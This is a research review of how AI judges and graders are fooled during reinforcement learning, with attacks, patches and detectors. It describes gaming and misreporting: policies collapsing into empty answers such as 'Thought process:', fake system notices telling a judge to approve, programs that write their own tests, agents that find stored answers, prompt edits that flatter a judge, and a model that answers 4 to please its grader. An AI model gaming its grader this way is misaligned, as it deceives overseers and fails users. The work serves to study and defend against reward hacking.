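A judge that is given the correct answer should be harder to fool than a reward model, which has to recognise a good answer unaided. Many developers use such a judge to train models on maths and science questions. It reads the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, then replies YES if the two answers match and NO if they don't. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO. A simple program could compare the answers with less compute, but it might not recognise that "one half" and "0.5" are the same.

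Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that LLM judges often accept answers with no content. They trained a judge to reject such answers, and other researchers then attacked it with strings that were not in its training data.

### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues discovered the error when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5 72B as the judge. During the run, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It replied "Thought Process:" and nothing more to 94% of them, and answered most of the others with a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct, so an empty answer was more likely to be marked correct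 than a real attempt on all but the easiest questions.

### Ten strings and ten judges

To learn how common the error was, the researchers chose ten strings. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openers such as "Solution", three of them in other languages. They submitted each string as the whole answer to about 18,000 questions from five test sets, which ranged from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad problems, and ran the judges at temperature zero. Since none of the strings answers anything, every YES was an error, and the researchers could count the errors without reading the answers.

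The table gives the false-positive rates for seven of the ten existing judges tested. The last column gives each judge's highest rate for any one string on any one test set.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
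| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 to 14 billion weights offered the best compromise between accuracy and resistance to empty answers. The two largest models accepted more empty answers. The smallest, with half a billion weights, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers were close to useless. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of with the answer it should be grading. They had noticed Claude doing this.

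If the researchers' explanation is right, a judge that isn't shown the question should make the error less often. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of harder school problems. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. The test therefore only partly supports their explanation. Still, because the error was repeatable, the researchers could find a likely cause and a fix for maths that takes almost no effort, as the argument for AI graders would lead us to expect.

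A more familiar remedy, asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority verdict of five runs, did less well. The researchers tried it on four of the judges. It cut Qwen2.5 72B's average on one general test set from 51.4% to 5.3%, but it raised Qwen2.5 7B's on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. The experiment changed the prompt and the number of votes together, so their effects can't be separated.

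### Twenty thousand first sentences

For the patch, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to turn Qwen2.5 7B into a specialised judge, Multi-sub RM. They took 20,000 questions from this set, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, usually one just restating what the problem asks for. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, made sure that none of the ten test strings was among them, and trained two new judges, called Master-RM, on the combined data.

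The smaller Master-RM, also based on Qwen2.5 7B, accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average and never more than 2.9%. It was not simply rejecting everything, since it was right 94.5% of the time on VerifyBench, a test with answers that people had checked, compared with 95.0% for Multi-sub RM. On a harder version of the test, it did slightly better than Multi-sub RM.

Much of the improvement came from the earlier data, however. Multi-sub RM, which was trained without the 20,000 sentences, already accepted the ten strings only 1.1% of the time, though 11.5% in the worst case. Adding the sentences eliminated most of the remaining acceptances.

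Zhao and colleagues also showed that new strings are easy to find. They searched 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for ones close in meaning to three of their English strings, and tested six of them on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted them between 0.3% and 50% of the time, depending on the string and the test set. They did not report training a policy with Master-RM as the judge.

### A search for unfamiliar strings

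Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, replaced the hand-picked list with an automatic search. They wanted strings that a policy might write by itself, so they let a judge's own language model continue from the point where a solution should begin, and collected the likeliest continuations of up to seven tokens. They then submitted each one as an answer. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the judge's scores for the two possible verdicts, the judge replies YES whenever

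$$F = z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}}$$

is negative. The search kept the strings that made $F$ negative for a wrong answer. It took 30 to 40 minutes on one processor for each judge and test set.

Perplexity measures how natural a string is to a language model. If the model gives the string's $n$ tokens the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right).$$

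Three tokens with a probability of 10% each have a perplexity of 10, and a model would write them about once in 1,000 tries. The most natural strings from the search had perplexities between 1 and 100. Strings from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the guided search that Christian and colleagues used on reward models, had perplexities of a million or more. At a perplexity of a million, a model would write a particular three-token string about once in $10^{18}$ tries, so a policy would practically never come across it.

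Li and colleagues ran the search on six general-purpose judges with four test sets each. In 22 of the 24 combinations, it found a working string for more than 90% of the questions. They also tried the strings on specialised judges, including Master-RM and Multi-sub RM. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one string worked.

| Judge | AIME (olympiad level) | MATH | GSM8K | Mixed subjects |
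|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | 2.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| Master-RM | 2.3% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 2.3% |

In the same tests, Master-RM's error rate was at or near zero on Zhao and colleagues' ten strings but between 2% and 10% on new strings. Multi-sub RM, which shares Master-RM's base model and 160,000 training examples, did almost equally well on the new strings. The 20,000 sentences that had nearly eliminated the known error therefore added very little protection against unfamiliar strings. Most of Master-RM's resistance to new strings seems to come from ordinary practice at comparing answers.

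These percentages count a question even if only one string out of hundreds works on it. For Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, the best single string worked on 32.7% of the questions, the best ten together on 61.5%, and all 936 on 99.9%. A policy that settles on one string would therefore be rewarded on at most 32.7% of the questions. By the same reasoning, no single string in the pool could fool Master-RM on more than 10% of the questions in any test set. A policy that solves more than 10% of its problems would get less reward by answering all of them with one of these strings, although it might still gain by using a string on problems it can hardly ever solve.

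Li and colleagues tested Master-RM with strings that had fooled other models. They did not run the search on Master-RM, and running it there might find more strings that fool the model.

### Adding a string to a wrong answer

In a second test, Li and colleagues built wrong answers by taking the reference answer to a different question, wrapping it in a phrase such as "Final answer:", and adding one of the strings at the end. Master-RM and Multi-sub RM accepted none of these answers on 200 questions. Among the unpatched general-purpose judges, the share of questions on which at least one string worked ranged from 3.5% for Qwen2.5 7B to 27.5% for a small Llama model. Omni-Judge, another specialised judge, did worst at 58.1%.

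The most likely reason for the difference is that a wrong answer gives the judge something to compare with the reference. If the reference is 432 and the submission is 216, the mismatch is obvious. When the submission is empty, the judge has to detect that the answer is missing, and it may substitute its own solution.

Li and colleagues call the added-string test the more realistic one, which is true only if the policy still tries to solve the problem. A policy in training controls its whole answer and can drop the wrong solution if an empty answer earns more reward, as the one in Zhao and colleagues' failed run did. The two tests together suggest having a simple program reject any answer that doesn't state a result in a fixed place. The policy would then have to give a result the judge can check. Li and colleagues did not test this defence.

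The researchers tested whether removing suspicious text would help. Many of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge imitated the hidden markers that separate speakers in a chat, or contained words such as "answer". Discarding all such strings cut the share of questions on which at least one string worked from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3 30B, a newer general-purpose judge. One everyday conversational word, submitted as the whole answer, fooled Qwen3 30B on 50% to 87% of the questions, depending on the test set, and a filter that banned ordinary words would also reject good answers.

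### Patches that fit their own examples

The strings from the search can also serve as training data for a patch. Li and colleagues wrote 10,000 examples for each judge they wanted to harden. Half were correct answers in various casual forms, labelled YES. The other half, labelled NO, were bare strings, wrong answers, and strings inside plausible solutions.

Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama 3, was retrained only on strings found with Llama models and then tested on strings found with Qwen and Gemma models. Several ways of choosing the training strings were tried.

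| Strings used in training | Questions with a working Llama string | Questions with a working Qwen or Gemma string |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues' ten | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| The ten that had worked on the most questions | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| All 265, chosen at random | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| All 265, with nine types represented equally | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Ten, covering all nine types | 0.1% | 4.0% |
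| Fifty, spread over the types | 0.7% | 99.9% |

The last column shows that two of the patches made the judge far worse than it was with no patch. A developer who looked only at the middle column would miss this, because every patch appears to work there. Testing the judges on correct answers wouldn't have revealed the damage either, since all six patched judges still accepted them.

Li and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity. Two types made up most of the 265 strings, so a random sample taught the judge little about the others. They give the same explanation for the failure with fifty strings, 41 of which came from two types. This is plausible, but they appear to have trained each of the smaller versions only once, so the swings from 4% to nearly 100% may partly reflect luck. In the same experiment, Multi-sub RM stayed at or below 1% with five, ten, twenty or fifty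 strings.

Hardening worked much better on Qwen3 30B. Before hardening, strings from other model families got past it on 98.3% of questions, and even hardening with randomly chosen strings reduced that to 0.4%. The researchers then repeated the search on two models with a different random starting point and collected 3,954 strings that the first search had missed. At least one of these got past the hardened judge on 10.3% of questions. Some of that increase is due to the larger pool, which gives each question more chances to fail.

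### Training against a hardened judge

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained policies against their repaired judge. They used a tiny policy, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and 500 problems from MATH. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote four answers to each of four problems, for a total of 8,000 answers per run. Training favoured answers that scored better than the others for the same problem. The researchers did ten runs with the original Qwen3 30B as the judge and ten with the repaired version, then repeated the experiment on GSM8K. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

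With the original judge, 5 of the 10 runs on MATH and 3 of the 10 on GSM8K collapsed, but none did with the hardened judge. The average number of wrong answers accepted per run on MATH fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40.

Of the policy's 13,190 wrong answers that the original judge accepted across 20 runs, 88% were empty. In one run, the policy wrote coherent mathematics for the first 150 steps but was submitting empty answers by step 170. The hardened judge accepted only 74 empty answers in its 20 runs.

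None of the ten runs collapsed, which is encouraging, but the true collapse rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. In two of the MATH runs and one of the GSM8K runs with a retrained judge, the policy's answers still shrank to almost nothing, even though the judge now rewarded few empty ones.

Li and colleagues also trained a stronger policy, Qwen2.5 7B, against the original judge, which accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs. None of these runs counts as a collapse, and some of the errors may be ordinary grading mistakes. But the researchers found that the stronger policy still exploited the judge, though less often because it could solve more problems. They did not test this policy against the hardened judge, so nobody has shown that the patch works against a policy of even this modest size.

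Another experiment used General-Verifier as the judge, and all five runs collapsed. In each run, about half of all the answers were wrong but accepted. When the policy's answer broke off before reaching a result, the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the answer. With Omni-Judge, training went normally even without a patch, because the tiny policy never produced the chat markers that fool that judge.

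| Judge | MATH questions with a working string | Training runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, original | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen3 30B, hardened | 13% | 0 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge, original | 99% | None |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 |

The pools of strings differed between rows, so the middle column allows only a rough comparison. Still, the judge with the best result in the search was the worst one to train against. (Zhao and colleagues had found that General-Verifier accepted one of their ten strings on 87% of olympiad problems, while Li and colleagues report no successes with the same ten on those problems. The two teams may have run it differently.) A search shows how a judge responds to the strings tried, but it can't predict which strings a particular policy will write. General-Verifier's flaw involved unfinished solutions, which the search did not target.

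### Repairing the grader before the policy

Li and colleagues started each run with a fresh policy. But a developer who discovers a flaw in the grader late may already have a policy that learned from it, and repairing the grader alone won't change what the policy learned. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for repairing both the grader and the policy. It focuses on safety, where the grader is a reward model that should give harmful answers low scores.

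A third language model, called the Safety Mentor, writes requests that disguise a harmful aim. It builds each request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes one harmful reply and one safe reply. The reward model scores both replies, while the policy answers the request itself and a separate AI judge rates how harmful its answer is. If the reward model scores the harmful reply higher but the policy answers safely, only the reward model needs repair. If the policy gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it low, ordinary training can correct the policy. The dangerous cases are harmful answers that the reward model scores high, because training will reinforce them.

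When an attack succeeds, the search becomes up to 40% more likely to choose that attack's ingredients again, with a cap so that no single ingredient dominates. It also favours related ingredients, since a reward model that misses one kind of deception may miss similar kinds.

The reward model is repaired first. It trains on the cases it got wrong, along with ordinary preference data and examples of harmless requests that a model should not refuse. The policy then trains on the repaired model's scores. If the policy went first, it would train again on the faulty scores. Liang and colleagues report that the method made their small policy, Qwen3 1.7B, considerably safer without loss of ability. However, they measured safety with an AI judge, so a kind of harm that the judge misses could go undetected in both the search and the final test.

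### A judge prompt tuned on 15 examples

Many developers patch a judge by rewriting its instructions, which takes fewer resources than retraining it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of doing this at work, with a second language model proposing the changes. One judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. With a prompt tuned on 15 code directories, it gave exactly the same score as the human experts 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, using the same prompt, it agreed with the reference scores only 51.9% of the time.

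Those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the full set included the 15 and the judge still matched the same 12, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting to the small set probably doesn't explain the whole gap. With only 15 cases, chance can change the match rate a lot. Senior engineers had also scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and another language model, adjusted to imitate them, had scored the other 39, so part of the gap may be disagreement between two AI systems.

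Wahi also had little success improving the judge on the full set. Four rounds of changes, including tighter definitions and limits on the score for code with known faults, reduced its matches from 25 to 23. The only clear gain came from making the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised matches to 28 with the scoring guide unchanged. These differences are small and come from single runs by one author, but they fit the pattern in Li and colleagues' patches, where adding examples of known faults did not always improve the judge.

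Automatic tuning can also reward a broken patch. In an early version of Wahi's system, the second model replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing scores, and the software recorded a 3 wherever it couldn't read a score. Because most human scores were near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the empty instructions as the best version, but a person caught the mistake.

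In another of Wahi's projects, the second model was improving an AI agent that reviewed contracts, and a judge graded the agent's explanations. The model rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with words the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding faults. Repeatedly editing the prompt and keeping the highest-scoring version was enough to exploit the judge, without any change to the agent's weights.

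Wahi now lets fixed rules in ordinary code overrule a judge's approval, and plants a few test cases that no honest system can pass. The idea for these test cases came from a set of 47 contracts, in which one faulty case required the agent to report a harmless full stop as a serious violation. Agents that scored a perfect 47 had passed that case because they had found the stored answers. Without access to the answer files, the same system scored 68.1%.

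### The four tests

| Test | Master-RM | Hardened Qwen3 30B | Code-quality judge prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Yes, after a training run failed | Yes, by automatic search | Yes, by comparison with reference scores |
| Reproduced | Yes, with the same strings on judges from several companies | Yes, in repeated training runs | Yes, on a fixed set of code |
| Repaired | Yes for the known strings, but with little added protection against new ones | Largely, though fresh strings worked on about 10% of questions | On 15 examples, but much less on the full set |
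| Held under optimisation | No published training run | Yes, in 20 short runs with a tiny policy | Not tested |

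## Which flaw a policy exploits first, and what happens after a patch

Developers can rarely repair every flaw in a judge, so it helps to know which one a policy will exploit first. Predicting this requires looking at both the judge and the policy, because a judge can reward a bad answer only if the policy writes it. Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges and found that the bad answer a judge accepts most often correctly predicted the first exploit only half the time.

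### How GRPO rewards an answer

The researchers trained their policies with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same question. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 questions, or 256 in all. The judge gave every answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm converted the reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

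$r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the eight answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how much they differ. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the others get −0.35. If it accepts seven, each of them gets only 0.35. If it accepts all eight or none, the policy learns nothing from that question. A reward therefore has the most effect when it is rare, whether the judge gives it to a correct solution or an empty answer.

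### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted 14 types, or patterns, of empty or evasive answer that they had searched for in their policy's ordinary work, using a typical example of each on 471 maths questions. The patterns included a lone curly bracket, the words "Thought process:", a fake system notice with instructions for the judge to approve, and a claim that "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct.

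The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, almost never wrote such answers by itself, so the researchers taught it to by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers trained three versions of the policy and rotated these percentages among the patterns, so that each pattern was rare in one version and common in another, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it.

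They then predicted which pattern each policy would exploit first from its exposure, the number of rewarded answers of that type to expect per step at the start of training:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the pattern's propensity (the share of the policy's answers that fit it), and $a$ is the judge's false-positive rate for it.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 held-back questions twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had neither.

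False-positive rates are still useful as a rough screen. In the runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 94% of the time, and higher exposure about 97% of the time. The rates rule out the many patterns that judges almost always reject, but they are less helpful for choosing among the rest.

### Two patterns at a time

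The main runs were artificial because the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In six more runs, the researchers taught the policy only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples.

In one pair, the "advanced algorithms" claim made up 2% of the examples, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. A claim that unnamed theorems proved the answer made up 1%, and the judge accepted it 90% of the time. If the policy wrote each claim as often as it had seen it, the expected rewards per step would be

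$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.61 \approx 3.1 \quad \text{and} \quad 256 \times 0.01 \times 0.90 \approx 2.3.$$

The judge accepts the algorithms claim less often, but that claim would earn more rewards. The true gap was wider, because the fine-tuned policy wrote the theorem claim in only about 0.6% of its answers. The table gives the exposures the researchers measured before training, for the first of the two runs with each pair.

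| Pair | Pattern | Share of examples | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algorithms claim | 2.0% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 1 | Theorem claim | 1.0% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Curly bracket | 2.0% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes, at step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 1.0% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| 3 | Theorem claim | 1.8% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
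| 3 | Fake system notice | 2.0% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. An auditor who looked only at false-positive rates would have chosen the wrong pattern in the first two pairs, and one who looked only at the policy's habits would have chosen the wrong one in the third.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, a pattern typically earned a few hundred rewards before exploitation took hold, so one with twice the exposure took about half as many steps. The researchers' formula, roughly 280 divided by the exposure, predicted step 82 for the first run in the table, where exploitation began at step 60. Exploitation also began earlier than predicted in the other two-pattern runs, though within the range the researchers had recorded in advance.

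These predictions depended on the judges' consistency. Early in training, the judges accepted the patterns at rates close to those in the audit, so the audit results were still informative. This is good evidence that repeatable errors are easier to study, although the researchers used the audit to forecast exploitation, not to prevent it.

### Why another flaw can take over

Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the policy later switched to the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often. The switches began 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first pattern took hold, and the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300.

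The policy switches because training compares each answer with the average for its group. Early in training, the judge accepts about a fifth of the policy's answers, so an answer it accepts 61% of the time does far better than average. Once that answer fills most of each group, the average approaches 61% and the answer loses its advantage, while one that the judge accepts 90% of the time still does better than average. In the remaining run, the policy had stopped writing the theorem claim by then, so it could not switch to it.

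An auditor therefore needs both numbers. Exposure at the start shows which flaw is urgent. A high false-positive rate shows which flaw could replace it after a patch, if the policy still occasionally produces the answer that exploits that flaw.

### Why exploitation needed hard questions

Lyu and colleagues trained on hard questions, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs with hard questions and a policy that had learned the patterns, but in none of the 12 runs with easy questions. Some patterns on the easy questions did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

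The judges accepted 14.7% of the pattern answers on both the easy and the hard questions. But early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 61% to 67% of all answers to easy questions and only 19% to 23% of those to hard ones. An accepted exploit on a hard question therefore competed with fewer accepted answers, and got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on an easy one.

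A pattern also has to earn more reward than the policy's average answer, as in the invented example where honest attempts earned reward 20% of the time. One of the judges accepted the curly bracket 63% of the time. That is much better than the policy's ordinary answers do on hard questions, but about the same as they do on easy ones, where training therefore does little to reinforce the bracket.

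The comparison is imperfect because the two sets came from different mixtures of sources. The gap in acceptance remained when the researchers looked only at questions from a single source, but they did not repeat the training with that restriction.

### Four simulated patches

To test what a patch would do, the researchers repeated four of the runs on hard questions with one pattern blocked. A program recognised the pattern and rejected it every time, while the judge graded everything else as before. This is more reliable than retraining the judge, as was done with Master-RM, because the block covers the whole pattern and cannot alter the judge's other verdicts.

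Two runs blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy still exploited the same flaw first as it had without the patch, because that flaw was a different pattern. In these runs, a developer who patched the pattern with the highest false-positive rate would not have changed the first failure, though the patch might have kept that pattern from taking over later.

In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, starting 10 and 20 steps later than before. At 256 answers per step, those delays equal 2,560 and 5,120 training answers. With one judge, the policy moved to the pattern with the next-highest exposure, as the researchers had predicted.

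The prediction failed with the other judge. The fake system notice had the highest remaining exposure, but the policy hardly used it and exploited the algorithms claim instead. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, while it accepted 26% of all the policy's answers at the start. Exposure counts the rewards that an answer earns but ignores the times it is rejected, when GRPO makes it less likely. The average advantage of a pattern is roughly

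$$\frac{a - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

where $q$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. For the notice, this is $(0.30 - 0.26)/0.44$, or about 0.09. For the algorithms claim, which the judge accepted 61% of the time, it is about 0.80. Each attempt at the notice therefore did little to encourage the next.

Multiplying this average advantage by the pattern's propensity gives a score that is better than exposure in some respects, since it also explains why patterns failed to spread on easy questions. But this score also mispredicted this run. It ranked the theorem claim first, which had slightly more exposure than the algorithms claim. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four patched runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any of them.

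The delays were short partly because the researchers had seeded each policy with all 14 patterns. When they blocked one, another was already common enough to replace it. In an ordinary policy, the next flaw might be much rarer, so a single patch could last longer. The runs show that blocking one flaw may leave a close substitute, but a developer can't use them to predict how long a patch will last in practice.

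### The judge that no policy exploited

No policy exploited the judge xVerify in any of its six runs. It has half a billion weights, and its developers built it to check answers. It accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4% of the audit questions. Even if a policy wrote one of them 4% of the time, the exposure would be about $256 \times 0.04 \times 0.004$, or 0.04 rewarded answers per step. No pattern in the main runs spread with an exposure below 1.92.

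The contrast with the patched runs suggests that a developer should reduce every known flaw to a low rate before training, because removing the worst one may just change which flaw the policy exploits. It also shows that a consistent grader isn't necessarily easy to exploit. However, the evidence on xVerify covers only these 14 patterns and a small policy. General-Verifier had also rejected the strings in an automatic search, but a policy then exploited it with unfinished solutions.

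These problems are hard to predict from a grader's accuracy on genuine work. One team had trained a small DeepSeek model to check answers, which raised its accuracy on the policy's genuine work from 93.3% to 97.9%. After the training, its acceptance of the curly bracket also rose, from 13% to 63%. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard questions, policies exploited the original model in one run out of three and the more accurate version in all three.

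The study is limited mainly by its scale. All the runs used one small policy on maths questions with whole-number answers, and the 12 exploited runs came from only three fine-tuned versions of it. Without seeding, the combined exposure of all 14 patterns would have been below 0.03, even if the judge had accepted every one. Exploitation would then take around 10,000 steps if the timing formula held for such rare answers, which nobody has tested. But Zhao and colleagues' larger policy collapsed into "Thought process:" without seeding, so natural exploitation can happen sooner.

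### Timing in programming tasks

Work on programming also suggests that the starting policy and the flaw don't fully determine the outcome. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs with two small models and two known loopholes. One loophole let the policy write the tests its program had to pass. The other let it see some of the tests and write a program that returned only the expected results. The researchers measured when cheating first made up half of all answers.

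A policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate (how much each step changes the model), and it varied even between runs with identical settings. An auditor therefore cannot use a flaw's starting frequency alone to promise that one training plan is safer than another. This doesn't contradict the results on exposure, which compared flaws within a single run.

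Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator, which learned from ten runs of the smaller model and predicted when cheating would start in the larger one. Its estimates of the typical starting point were off by 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of each plan. They used it to choose four problem orders, which delayed cheating by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. Training on easy problems first tended to make cheating start earlier, possibly because it left the hard problems together at the end, when correct answers were too rare to compete with cheating.

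Reordering problems delays exploitation but doesn't repair anything. The researchers thought the delay was useful because repairs may not keep up with new loopholes. They cite an August 2026 report from Anthropic that loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed.

### Biases planted in a judge

The flaws described so far involved answers that were plainly empty or programs that cheated on a test. Many judges score essays, advice and other open-ended answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Their biases can be harder to separate from good judgement. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such biases to make them visible. In their system, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer normally and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The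 policy trains on the total, but the researchers can see both parts.

The researchers planted four preferences: for certain words, warm closing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a particular three-part format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each preference on two tasks: following detailed instructions and answering health questions. They counted exploitation as starting at the training step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature had both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result.

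| Task | Planted preference | Start of exploitation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing phrases | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm closing phrases | Never | Not reported |
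| Health | Three-part format | Never | Not reported |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in any other answer. A ratio of 1 means no connection. If 10% of good answers and 18% of the others had the feature, the ratio would be about 0.5.

Policies generally began exploiting a feature early if it was unrelated to answer quality or more common in better answers. Self-praise, which was more common in weaker answers, took hundreds of steps longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the genuine criteria suppresses a feature of weak answers before the policy can learn that it earns a bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this. However, the bonus was the same size in every run, so the judge's error alone cannot explain why exploitation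 started at step 68 in one run and step 478 in another. The researchers suspect that the planted features were rare in the tasks used for the two runs without exploitation, so those runs may have needed more time.

A policy also has to be able to produce the features the judge rewards. When prompted for each feature, the untrained policy produced the words, phrases and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. During training, the share of high-scoring answers with the format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected this.

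Exploiting the preference for self-praise made the policy worse at answering health questions. Its benchmark score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after, whereas training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

### Finding exploitation in the training logs

A developer with an ordinary judge sees only the total score, which rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting a bias. Wang and colleagues therefore built a detector, a language model that reads training logs without access to the separate bonus. It can open the answers from any step, count words and phrases, run its own calculations and keep notes on possible explanations. It compares early and late answers, identifies a feature the policy may have learned to exploit, and then searches the steps in between for when that feature began to spread.

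With its best underlying model, the detector found exploitation in all six logs where it occurred, for about five cents per log. In five of them, it estimated the starting step to within 16 steps of the reference. In the sixth, the three-part format, its estimate was 82 steps late, but the format had spread so gradually that different thresholds gave starting points anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

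Simpler monitors did much worse. A language model that examined three answers from each of 16 steps, one step at a time, missed exploitation in three of the six logs. Showing it the scores didn't help. An answer that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more looks harmless on its own, and the problem becomes visible only across steps, as nearly every answer begins to end that way.

A detector can find when exploitation starts but misidentify its cause. In one log, the planted preference was for that "feel free" ending. The detector cited the phrase as evidence but labelled the problem as longer answers. A developer who trusted the label might have penalised length and left the bonus for the phrase in place. Wang and colleagues did not use the detector's findings to repair a judge. All six logs in their comparison contained exploitation, so it cannot show how often the detector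 raises false alarms.

Still, the results support the earlier reply to the security objection, that a defender needs to notice only one of an exploit's many traces. The planted biases were well suited to this kind of detection because they left recognisable words and formats in the answers. Persuasive falsehoods would be harder to catch, since a language-model detector might classify them as true.

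### A policy that reasons about its grader

Exposure assumes that the policy must produce a bad answer by chance before training can reinforce it. A more capable policy might work out what its grader rewards and produce the answer deliberately. Researchers call this reward-seeking, which means that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking, which a model can learn as a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without knowing that a grader exists.

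*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. The model was a copy, saved partway through training, of a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had received no safety training.

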